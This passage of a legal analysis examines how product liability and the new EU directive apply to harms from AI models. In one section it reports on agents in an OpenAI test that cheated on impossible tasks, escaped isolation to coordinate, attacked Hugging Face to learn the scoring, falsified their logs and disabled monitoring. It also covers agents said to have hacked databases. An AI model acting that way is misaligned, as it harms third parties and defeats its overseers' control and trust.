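The ruling is about court procedure, but its reasoning is also relevant to causation. Seeborg thought that a model's tendency to encourage delusions and harm to others is not necessarily the same as a tendency to encourage delusions and self-harm. He added that OpenAI may have known about one risk and not the other, which matters for the warning claims. Evidence that OpenAI knew ChatGPT mishandled suicidal users would therefore help Soelberg's estate more than his mother's.

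Adams's estate has the better case in another respect, because strict liability protects bystanders as well as users. The California Supreme Court extended it to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), reasoning that they need more protection than buyers, who at least have a chance to inspect what they buy. Adams's estate does not allege that she used ChatGPT. If she never did, OpenAI cannot argue that she misused it or accepted its terms. OpenAI can still argue that her son's decision to kill her, not ChatGPT, was the legal cause of her death.

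### When a human act breaks the chain

American courts used to treat suicide as breaking the chain of causation between a defendant's conduct and the death. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a man injured in a train collision killed himself eight months later, and the Supreme Court held that the railroad was not liable for his death. Later courts made exceptions, mainly when the defendant had caused the mental illness that led to the suicide, or had custody of the person, as a hospital or jail does.

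OpenAI could cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that a church's pastors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a 24-year-old man who had received counselling from the church, or to refer him to a psychiatrist. A chatbot that people confide in resembles a pastor more than a hospital. However, *Nally* concerned a failure to help, while the families suing OpenAI mostly allege that ChatGPT made things worse, and their claims are about a product's design.

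The Second Restatement has a rule on third-party crimes that fits many of the AI cases. If a defendant's conduct is negligent at least partly because someone is likely to act in a certain way, that act does not relieve the defendant of liability, even if it is criminal. For example, a locksmith who installs a lock that opens with any key cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar, because the purpose of a lock is to keep burglars out.

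Courts have applied similar reasoning to words. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered money to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because reckless driving was a foreseeable result of the contest. The Sixth Circuit ruled for the defendants in *James v. Meow Media*, a school shooting case. It held that ideas are not products and found the shooter's reaction to video games too idiosyncratic for their makers to have anticipated.

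By this standard, suicide does not break the chain of causation when the alleged defect is a weak safeguard for suicidal users. OpenAI built its self-harm detection because users might harm themselves, so a death that a better safeguard would have prevented is within the risk that makes the design defective. A maker is generally responsible for misuse it can foresee, so OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms of use does not change this. The Florida case is less clear because the answer depends on how the defect is defined. An attack is the expected result if the defect is that ChatGPT helps users plan attacks, but a mass shooting is much further from the risk created by a design that only flatters users and prolongs conversations.

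Misuse is a better defence when the user worked hard to get the harmful answer. Suppose someone spends a weekend writing prompts to get past the pharmacy app's filters, obtains instructions for poisoning a relative, and uses them. The app maker could foresee that people would try this, but the relative's family would have to show that a reasonable filter would have withstood a weekend of attempts and that the poisoner would not have found the same instructions elsewhere.

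### Harm that nobody asked for

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model. Some agents were mistakenly given impossible tasks, and many of these agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many of them recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

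Hugging Face said that the intruders accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No user had asked for the intrusion, so OpenAI cannot blame customer misuse.

But strict product liability probably does not apply, because OpenAI had not supplied these agents to anyone. Section 402A covers a person who "sells" a product, and the Third Restatement adds those who "otherwise distribute" one, including through leases and free samples. In *Delaney v. Towmotor* (1964), a federal appeals court applied strict liability to a forklift that its maker had only lent to a possible customer for a trial. A developer that gives outside testers early access to a model is in a similar position. A developer that runs a model on its own computers for its own purposes is more like a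 carmaker whose employee crashes a prototype on a public road. The injured person can sue for negligence but cannot claim that the company sold a defective car. Even if OpenAI was already selling one of the models, here it was using the model itself.

This is a large gap, because a model can do damage long before anyone can buy it, whereas a kettle normally becomes a danger to the public only when the factory ships it. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

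California avoided the problem by suing under laws other than product liability. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights the community shares. Neither law requires a sale. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

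The California Office of the Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. This is close to the enterprise liability argument for product liability, although the state mainly seeks penalties and changes in conduct. Restitution would return only money that OpenAI improperly obtained, so it would not pay for a victim's repairs.

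Public nuisance has already served as a substitute for product liability in California. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes despite knowing its dangers, and required them to pay to clean up older houses. Other states have been more reluctant. Oklahoma's Supreme Court, for example, rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021. Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT also pleads public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026), and in September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026).

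The Hugging Face incident also shows how difficult it can be to prove what AI agents did. METR's three investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, six days at OpenAI's offices, and about $400,000 worth of free computing to analyse them. They still had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were also false in places, because the agents under investigation had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale, but courts normally assume that a computer's log was not written to mislead.

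California had much less access. In its complaint, quoted in Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, a private claimant without the state's powers should expect a long fight over evidence.

### AB 316 and blaming the AI

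Announcing the suit, Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (quoted in Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). AB 316, a California statute in force since January 2026, already reflects this view. Under it, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in its defence that the AI did so autonomously.

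In the dosage example, the statute would cover the developer that trained the model, the app maker that modified it, and a pharmacy that used the app to advise customers. None of them could treat the model as an independent actor whose decision broke the chain of causation, as a criminal's decision sometimes does.

AB 316 creates no new liability. The claimant still has to prove a defect or carelessness, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that somebody else was at fault. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, for example, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agents chose to attack, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected hundreds of isolated agents to find one another and cooperate. Those two arguments rely on many of the same facts, so judges will have to decide when a defendant is really making the forbidden one. AB 316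 also does not decide whether the law should treat an AI as its company's legal agent.

### How jurors divide the fault

Jurors may blame the AI regardless of what the statute forbids lawyers to argue. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) tested this with 199 American participants recruited online. Each participant read two of four invented cases. The four involved a faked kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

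Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They did so most often in the cases about the manuscript and the deleted data, where the company's system had contributed to the harm. When participants could no longer blame the AI, they increased the share of fault for the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed it (73%), rather than simply moving the AI's share to the company.

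That 73% overstates the effect, because removing the AI raises the other parties' percentages even if the juror's opinion of them has not changed. Suppose a juror gives 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the other three shares total 85%, and scaling them to 100% raises the victim's share to about 12%. Allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues found a shift toward the victim or the user in 26 of 95 responses, or 27%.

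The weight-loss case is the most worrying for the methotrexate patient. A man with kidney trouble followed a diet plan that a friend had obtained from an AI. With the AI excluded, participants gave the man 64% of the fault on average, although the researchers had written the case to suggest about 50%. One participant stressed that he had ignored advice to see a doctor. A jury might likewise blame the patient for not phoning a pharmacist. But the participants were online volunteers who each read one paragraph, so they are a rough guide to a real jury, which hears witnesses and deliberates. The study also asked about carelessness rather than defects.

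The patient's share of the fault matters because courts can reduce an award even under strict liability. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the California Supreme Court applied comparative fault, which reduces damages by the claimant's percentage of the fault, to defective products. Some states go further, and since 2023 Florida has barred most negligence claimants who are more than 50% at fault from recovering anything. The patient can reply that, under the commentary on section 402A, merely failing to discover a defect is not a defence, and that believing a confident answer from a pharmacy app is arguably such a failure.

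How much the patient recovers also depends on how the law divides liability between the companies. Suppose the patient's loss is $500,000, and a jury assigns 10% of the fault to the patient, 60% to the app maker and 30% to the developer. If the app maker is bankrupt and each company owes only its own share, the patient gets $150,000 from the developer. Under joint and several liability, which lets a claimant collect the whole award from any one defendant, the developer pays $450,000. Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of AI. California already applies it to companies in the same chain of distribution when a claimant wins on strict liability.

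When the other wrongdoer is a criminal, some courts refuse to divide the fault. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court did not let the businesses responsible for a car park's poor security reduce their share of the fault by blaming a gunman. The legislature reversed that rule in 2023 for property owners and managers, but the change does not mention product makers. It may therefore matter a great deal to Joshi whether her claims count as product claims.

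### Which losses count

The methotrexate patient suffered a bodily injury, so product liability covers the hospital bill, the lost wages and the pain. Many people harmed by AI models suffer losses other than bodily injury.

Someone who suffers a physical injury can usually recover for the mental distress that comes with it, but courts restrict claims for distress alone. In *R.J. v. Humana of Florida* (1995), a man lived for about a year and a half with a mistaken diagnosis of HIV. Florida's Supreme Court held that he could not recover for his anguish unless he had also suffered some physical injury, for example from unnecessary treatment. A user in Florida whom a chatbot wrongly diagnosed with a fatal illness would face the same obstacle. A user who developed delusions but had no physical injury might face it too, although other states are less strict.

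Owners can recover for damage to property other than the defective product itself. If a model gives wrong advice about wiring and a house burns down as a result, the owner can claim for the house. Deleted data is harder to classify. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), an insurance dispute, a federal appeals court held that computer data and software were not tangible property. Another court might decide differently in a product liability case, especially if the data is expensive to replace.

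The economic loss rule excludes purely financial losses from product liability and leaves them to contract law. Traynor, the judge who wrote *Greenman*, explained why two years later in *Seely v. White Motor* (1965). A haulier whose new truck bounced violently wanted his money back and compensation for lost business. Traynor thought that manufacturers should be liable for physical injuries their goods cause, but that buyers and sellers can agree who bears the risk that a product performs badly. The haulier won, but only because the seller had given a written warranty.

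The rule suits two businesses negotiating over a truck better than it suits someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot and accepts terms that disclaim nearly everything. It also excludes many people who have no contract with the developer. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near Los Angeles lost customers after a huge gas leak drove residents away. The California Supreme Court refused to let them recover in negligence, partly because it saw no clear way to limit liability if every affected business could sue.

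The table shows how these rules apply to some common failures of AI models, assuming that a court accepts that the model is a product and finds it defective.

| Failure | Main loss | Covered by product liability? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose, taken by the patient | Bodily injury | Yes |
| Wrong wiring advice, followed by a fire | A house | Yes |
| An agent deletes a firm's records | Data | Unsettled |
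| Wrong diagnosis that causes months of fear | Mental harm | Often not, without physical injury |
| Invented cases in a legal brief | A fine or a lost case | No |
| Wrong tax advice | Penalties | No |
| Faulty code that closes an online shop | Lost sales | No |
| A false accusation against a named person | Reputation | No, but defamation law may apply |

The failures alleged in *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic PBC*, a suit that advocacy groups filed against five AI companies in November 2026, would mostly fall outside product liability. According to the complaint, AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. None of these incidents, as described, injured anyone or damaged physical property. The groups are asking for court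 orders under the Unfair Competition Law, not damages.

The economic loss rule also skews developers' incentives. A developer that sells one model for both medical questions and tax returns could face strict liability for one wrong dose, while thousands of wrong tax answers would cost it little beyond refunds and lost customers. It therefore has good reason to put more work into the medical answers, which is sensible because poisoning is a worse harm than overpaying tax. But it has much less reason to fix errors that cost a million users fifty dollars each, even though the total loss of $50 million would equal that from a hundred injuries like the methotrexate patient's.

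## The European directive that makes software a product

In the United States, judges decide case by case whether a chatbot app is a product, but the European Union has settled most of that question by statute. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products launched on 9 December under neither law, so the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date.

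A directive requires the EU's 27 member states to change their own laws, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey from late summer, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October, as Hausding (2026) notes in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, and passed the act that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria invited comments on a draft until 12 November, but by 4 December its government had still not put a bill before parliament, as Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

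These delays matter to injured people because, under *Faccini Dori v. Recreb* (1994), nobody can enforce a directive against a private company until the state has put it into national law. Judges must read existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but Austria's current statute defines a product as a physical thing, which leaves them little room to include software.

The starting date also excludes products already on sale. Article 4(8) defines "placing on the market" as the first time a company makes a product available in the Union. A chatbot launched in 2025 therefore stays under the 1985 law, and lawyers have long disputed whether that law covers software. Under recital 40, however, a substantially modified product counts as placed on the market at the time of the change. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles, which guide judges but do not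 bind them.) Companies and claimants will probably argue about whether replacing the model behind a chatbot makes it a new product.

### Hosted chatbots and bare models

Article 4(1) defines a product as any movable thing and expressly includes electricity, raw materials and software. Recital 13 gives AI systems as an example of software. Software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or the user reaches it over a network. OpenAI could therefore not escape product liability in Europe merely because ChatGPT runs on its own servers. But the Directive does not cover services as such, so courts still have to distinguish software that a company supplies remotely from a service it performs with software.

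The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes three ways a digital offering could fall under the Directive. The Institute is an independent association of lawyers whose earlier drafts influenced the legislation. The Institute calls its answers tentative because only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can settle the questions.

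The most direct route is to treat the offering itself as the product. This applies when the customer uses the software, as a driver uses a car, but not when the company uses it on the customer's behalf, as a taxi firm does. To tell these apart, the Institute looks at who chose the software for the task, who decides when to run it, who types in the input, and who first checks the output. A person who confides in a companion chatbot does all of these things, so the chatbot is a product. An app that tells someone a melanoma is harmless is also a product. If a hospital uses a similar system and misses a patient's cancer, the developer has supplied a product and the hospital has provided a service.

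A company that builds software and uses it to provide a service may be liable as the software's manufacturer. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital's pharmacy prepared a fluid for flushing donor kidneys, and a second hospital under the same authority used it. The fluid was defective and ruined a kidney meant for Henning Veedfald. The Court of Justice applied product liability although nobody had sold the fluid. By the same reasoning, a social media company could be liable as the manufacturer of the algorithm that selects its posts, even if the platform is a service. The Institute doubts that the court would apply this reasoning when the software and the service are closely interwoven.

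The remaining route treats the model as a component of the app on the customer's phone. Under Article 4(3), a digital service is a "related service" if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and Article 4(4) makes related services components of the product. Most chatbot apps do nothing without the model on the server, so the model would qualify. The Institute worries that this argument is far-fetched when the harm did not really come from the app. The argument is also seldom necessary for chatbots, because the direct route already covers them.

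A bare model, meaning a file of weights with no app around it, is harder to classify. The Directive does not define software. The Institute points to the Cyber Resilience Act, a Union law on the security of digital products, which defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers rather than instructions. The AI Act, the Union's 2024 regulation on AI, also distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system, which needs further parts such as a user interface. The classification seldom matters once somebody has built the model into an app, because Article 4(4) covers "any item, whether tangible or intangible", which makes the model a component whether or not it is software. Whether the weights are software remains an open question when a person downloads them, runs them at home and is injured.

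### Why information is excluded

Recital 13 excludes information, including media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software". The exclusion follows the Court of Justice's decision in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had recommended treating rheumatic pain with grated horseradish for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a severe skin reaction. The court held that the advice was a service and not part of the newspaper as a product, so the mistake did not make the newspaper defective. Like the American mushroom foragers, the reader could not hold the publisher strictly liable.

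A chatbot's wrong answer, taken alone, is also information. To avoid protecting it as such, the European Law Institute separates information that software only displays from information that it generates. It imagines a social media platform that shows a user an old post about a horseradish treatment, in which somebody typed eight hours instead of eight minutes. The platform only displayed the mistake, so it has the same protection as a newspaper. If the platform's AI writes the recipe from several sources and puts eight hours, the AI's own functioning caused the injury and the protection does not apply. The protection also does not apply if the AI picks the one wrong post from many correct ones because faulty training taught it to prefer the longest treatment.

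This seems the right way to read the recital, because the claim is then about software that produces dangerous answers, and the answer is only evidence of the defect. This reading also avoids the American difficulty of deciding whether a complaint concerns design or content. But the distinction between displaying text and generating it will be hard to apply to chatbots that search the web. If the pharmacy app quotes a web page that wrongly gives a daily schedule for methotrexate, the company can claim that it displayed somebody else's mistake. If the app paraphrases the page, it has generated the text, although the patient reads the same instruction. A court could still examine why the app chose that page, as in the Institute's last example.

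### Who has to pay

Article 8 makes the manufacturer of the finished product liable, including for defects in components it chose to build in. The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable. When either company is outside the Union, the injured person can also sue the importer or an authorised representative, meaning someone in the Union with a written mandate to act for the manufacturer. This may matter a good deal for American and Chinese models, since the AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative. Warehousing firms and distributors are liable only as a last resort.

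If several companies are liable, Article 12 lets the injured person collect the whole sum from any of them. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the others. A small software supplier can avoid that risk by contract when a larger manufacturer builds its software into a product. This does not help the app maker in the dosage example, because there the small company built the product and the large one supplied the software. The developer can also limit by contract what it owes the app maker, since Article 15 forbids such limits only against the injured person.

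Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others counts as a manufacturer. Where no product safety rule sets the threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard. Oddly, the more kinds of fine-tuning a developer foresees in its risk assessment, the fewer count as substantial. A company that sells a fine-tuned model under its own name is a manufacturer either way, because Article 4(10) treats anyone who puts their name or trademark on a product as its manufacturer.

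"Control" also has a wide meaning. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer controls a modification that it authorises or consents to. A developer that sells fine-tuning on its own servers arguably consents to every customer's changes, and could be liable for a defect those changes introduce. The American component-part rule is more favourable to such a developer. Recital 18 may soften the European rule, because under it a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible. A court could treat automated fine-tuning in the same way.

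Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for anyone to use and change would normally qualify. A company would not if it charged for the model or took users' personal data in exchange, and it is unclear whether a company that gives away weights to attract paying customers would. Many published models may not count as free and open-source in the first place, because their licences restrict their use. If an app maker builds an exempt model into a paid app, the app maker alone is liable for the model's defects.

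### The safety that people may expect

The Directive uses one definition of defectiveness rather than separate categories for manufacturing, design and warning defects. Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what the injured person hoped for. Article 7(2) lists factors for judges to consider, including how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, the needs of its intended users, and the effects of other products connected to it.

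Another factor is the product's ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. Lawmakers seem to have had in mind machines that change as people use them. Most general-purpose models don't learn in this sense, because their weights stay fixed until the developer replaces them. If users discover six months after release that a model can read handwritten prescriptions, the model has not acquired a new feature. But recital 32 goes further, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for behaviour that causes harm. A developer is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that it could not have predicted a particular answer.

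Warnings also protect companies less than in America. According to recital 31, a company cannot make a defective product safe by listing its possible side effects. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" might lower people's expectations of a general chatbot, since presentation is one of the factors, but it would not excuse the maker of a pharmacy app that gives dangerous doses.

The European Law Institute thinks that claimants may not need to show that the maker could have built the software differently. On this reading, they need to prove only that the software poses a danger that people could reasonably expect it not to pose. That would spare them the most expensive part of an American design claim, but scholars dispute whether judges may still weigh the cost of a safer design, as American courts do under the risk-utility test. The Institute also cautions that software always contains errors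 and that they are largely unavoidable. A single injury therefore does not prove a defect, and each national court will have to decide how many errors make a product defective.

Judges have some precedent for defects that appear in only a few cases. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice considered a group of pacemakers and defibrillators with an abnormally high risk of failure. It allowed courts to treat every device in the group as defective without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. Recital 30 of the directive repeats the idea. Users of a hosted model have a stronger case for the same treatment, because they all share one set of weights. Once one patient has proved that a version of the app is defective, the next patient should not have to prove it again.

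### Evidence and presumptions

Article 10(1) leaves the burden of proof on the claimant, but Articles 9 and 10 lighten it. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present technical evidence in a form people can understand. This is a large change in countries where claimants have had few ways to obtain an opponent's documents, though American discovery is still broader.

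Recital 42 requires companies to create new documents by compiling evidence they already have, but it does not clearly require them to run new experiments. If nobody at the developer has ever counted the methotrexate errors, a judge might order the developer to hand over its existing tests but not to put the question to the model ten thousand times. The patient would then need access to the model to run that test, and the Directive does not settle whether a model is evidence that a company must disclose.

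Under Article 10(2), the court presumes a defect in three situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product malfunctions in an obvious way during ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes.

Article 10(3) adds a presumption of causation when the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect.

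Lawmakers wrote the presumption in Article 10(4) with AI in mind. It applies if a claimant would still face "excessive difficulties" in proving the case after disclosure, in particular because of technical complexity. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works, or even why its workings make the case hard to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

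The change is greatest in countries such as Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true. American civil claimants already need to show only that their account is more likely than not, so Article 10(4) mostly brings the European standard of proof close to the American one. The article helps claimants least when they have good evidence. A patient who can show four errors in a thousand answers will struggle to argue that proof is excessively difficult, and would do better to call the wrong schedule an obvious malfunction. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the Directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

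### How a breach of the AI Act helps

The AI Act mainly gives regulators powers over companies and does not provide compensation. But a breach of the Act can help an injured person claim under the directive, because a product is defective if it lacks the safety that Union law requires. The claimant can use the presumption that a product is defective if it breaks safety rules. According to recital 46 of the directive, this presumption also applies when a product cannot keep the logs required by law.

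The strongest duties in the Act concern high-risk systems, which must be suitably accurate and keep records of their operation. The pharmacy app would probably be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs outside certification. The app maker would point to its statement that the app gives no medical advice, but that statement is hard to reconcile with selling an app that tells patients how to take their tablets. If the app needed certification and had none, the patient could also rely on that breach.

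The patient has less to gain from the duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers must document their models, and those with the most capable ones must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. The presumption applies only if the breached rule was meant to prevent the harm the claimant suffered, and a single overdose is not obviously the kind of harm these duties cover. Claimants in the first cases may also have fewer breaches to cite, because a package of amendments this year delayed a core part of the Act, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

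A company can't defend itself just by proving that it obeyed the AI Act. Under Article 11, compliance is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

### Defences while the maker keeps control

Article 11 lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that the product was probably not defective when it reached the market. A kettle company can use this defence when somebody damages the kettle later. Article 11(2) removes the defence for defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. Since Article 4(5) treats the ability to supply updates as control, the developer of a hosted model can rarely use the defence and is therefore liable for an update that introduces an error.

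The text is less clear about failures to update. Recital 51 states that the Directive creates no obligation to provide updates, and it mainly discusses security flaws. Article 11(2) refers more broadly to updates "necessary to maintain safety". Only the article is binding, so a developer that leaves a known dosing error in place should not be able to rely on the recital. Under Article 7(3), however, the company's later release of a better version does not by itself prove a defect.

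A company can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was in its control. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. Like the American state-of-the-art limit, this development-risk defence offers little protection for wrong answers that simple testing would reveal. It may help more with dangers that emerge only over months of conversation. Member states can restrict the defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it entirely.

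Misuse by a third party is a weaker defence in Europe than in America. Under Article 13, a company owes full compensation if a defect and a third party's act together caused the harm, for example when a criminal exploits a security flaw. It can owe less if the injured person was at fault. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

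### The losses it covers

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A user who develops clinical depression because of a defective chatbot could claim without a physical injury, which many American courts would not allow. The European Law Institute reads this wording as a clarification that may narrow some national laws, because it excludes distress that no doctor would diagnose. The man in Florida who lived with a mistaken diagnosis of HIV could recover damages in Europe only if the fear had made him ill.

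The Directive also covers the destruction or corruption of data, a change that Nicolas (2026) points out to app users in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. If an AI agent deletes a family's photographs, the family can claim the cost of recovering them unless a free backup exists. A freelance designer who uses one laptop for work and leisure can claim if a defective product burns the laptop, because Article 6 excludes only property used exclusively for work. Oddly, the designer can't claim for work files on the laptop, because data is excluded if it has any professional use.

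Only natural persons can claim compensation under the Directive, so a firm whose records an AI agent deletes has no case. Purely financial losses are not covered, so people who follow an AI system's wrong tax advice or are wrongly refused a loan by one are no better off than in America. Recital 24 also excludes discrimination and breaches of privacy when they are the only harm, although these are among the harms people most often fear from AI.

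### The methotrexate patient in Europe

Suppose the pharmacy app goes on sale in Germany in January 2027. The app maker is German, the developer is American, and the other facts are unchanged.

The app is a product under Article 4(1), and the model is a component. The patient can argue that the public is entitled to expect a pharmacy app never to tell someone to take a weekly drug daily, especially as its users are often ill. The patient could also call the answer an obvious malfunction. This argument has some force even at an error rate of one in 10,000, whereas an American court would probably want the patient to show that a better app was possible. Causation is simple, because bone marrow poisoning is a typical result of taking methotrexate every day. The app maker cannot use its terms of use to limit its liability.

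Whether the developer is liable depends on where the error came from. If the base model already made the error, the developer is liable for a defective component, unless the court decides that people are not entitled to expect a general-purpose model to be reliable about drugs. If fine-tuning on the developer's servers introduced the error, the developer may be liable because it consented to the change. If the app maker's instruction to turn every prescription into a daily routine caused the error, Article 11(1)(f) exempts the developer from liability because the defect lies in the design of the finished app.

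| | Under the Directive | In most American states |
|---|---|---|
| Is the app a product? | Yes | Unsettled |
| What must the patient show about the design? | It was less safe than people may expect | Usually, a safer design was worth its cost |
| Does a general warning help the company? | A little | Often more |
| Is the maker liable for an error that a later update introduced? | Yes, if it controls the update | Probably, but the rules are less clear |
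| Can the terms of use exclude liability? | No | Sometimes, for software |
| How does the patient get evidence? | Limited disclosure, with presumptions | Broad discovery, at high cost |

The European patient therefore has a better chance of winning but may receive less money. Damages for pain and suffering depend on national law, and German awards are far smaller than American ones. Public health insurance would have paid most of the hospital bill. Article 5(2) lets the insurer take over the patient's claim for that cost, so the law could be more effective than one would expect from a single patient's loss. German health insurers brought the *Boston Scientific* cases. An insurer that pays for several methotrexate poisonings a year can see the pattern in its own records and afford an expert.

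### What went with the AI Liability Directive

Alongside the Directive, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault, which the Directive leaves to national law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had been careless, courts could in some cases have presumed that the carelessness caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify European rules.

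The proposal would have helped people whom the Directive does not cover. A loan applicant who suspected discrimination might have obtained the bank's records, and a firm could have relied on the presumption in a claim over its deleted data. The proposal would also have helped people with claims against companies that use AI but did not make it, such as a pharmacy whose staff repeat the app's answer without checking. These claimants now depend on national rules, which differ considerably. The methotrexate patient lost less, because the proposal would still have required claimants to prove fault.

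Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the proposal on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". According to Stanciuc, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk". The comparison is a weak argument for a new law, because the Directive already treats AI products on the market much like chargers. Her demand for rules on testing and development is a better argument, because the Directive covers products that a company makes for its own use only if the company first uses them in the Union and in the course of a commercial activity. A test on American servers probably falls outside the Directive. Hugging Face could not have claimed in any case, since it is a company.

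Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also said repeatedly that the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. They may be right that the Act is enough to prevent harm, but its fines do not go to the people or businesses that an agent has harmed.

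### Objections from both sides

While lawmakers were drafting the Directive, technology trade groups opposed bringing standalone software under strict liability. They and medical device makers also argued that the presumptions come close to reversing the burden of proof. That overstates Article 10(4), which still requires the claimant to show that a defect is likely. The complaint about uncertainty is more convincing, because a company can't look up how many errors the public may expect from a chatbot, and judges in 27 countries may give different answers. Companies also have reason to worry about disclosure. Reed Smith warns that in-house lawyers' messages are not privileged in many member states, so a claimant may be able to obtain them.

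Januschewsky, an Austrian communications consultant who is about to release an app built with an AI coding tool, thinks the new rules matter more than the AI Act for small firms that make software. The Directive does not exempt these firms, and recital 56 bars countries from capping damages, so one serious injury could bankrupt a firm without insurance. But a cap would leave the injured person to bear the rest of the loss, and that person is even less able to insure against a company's mistakes.

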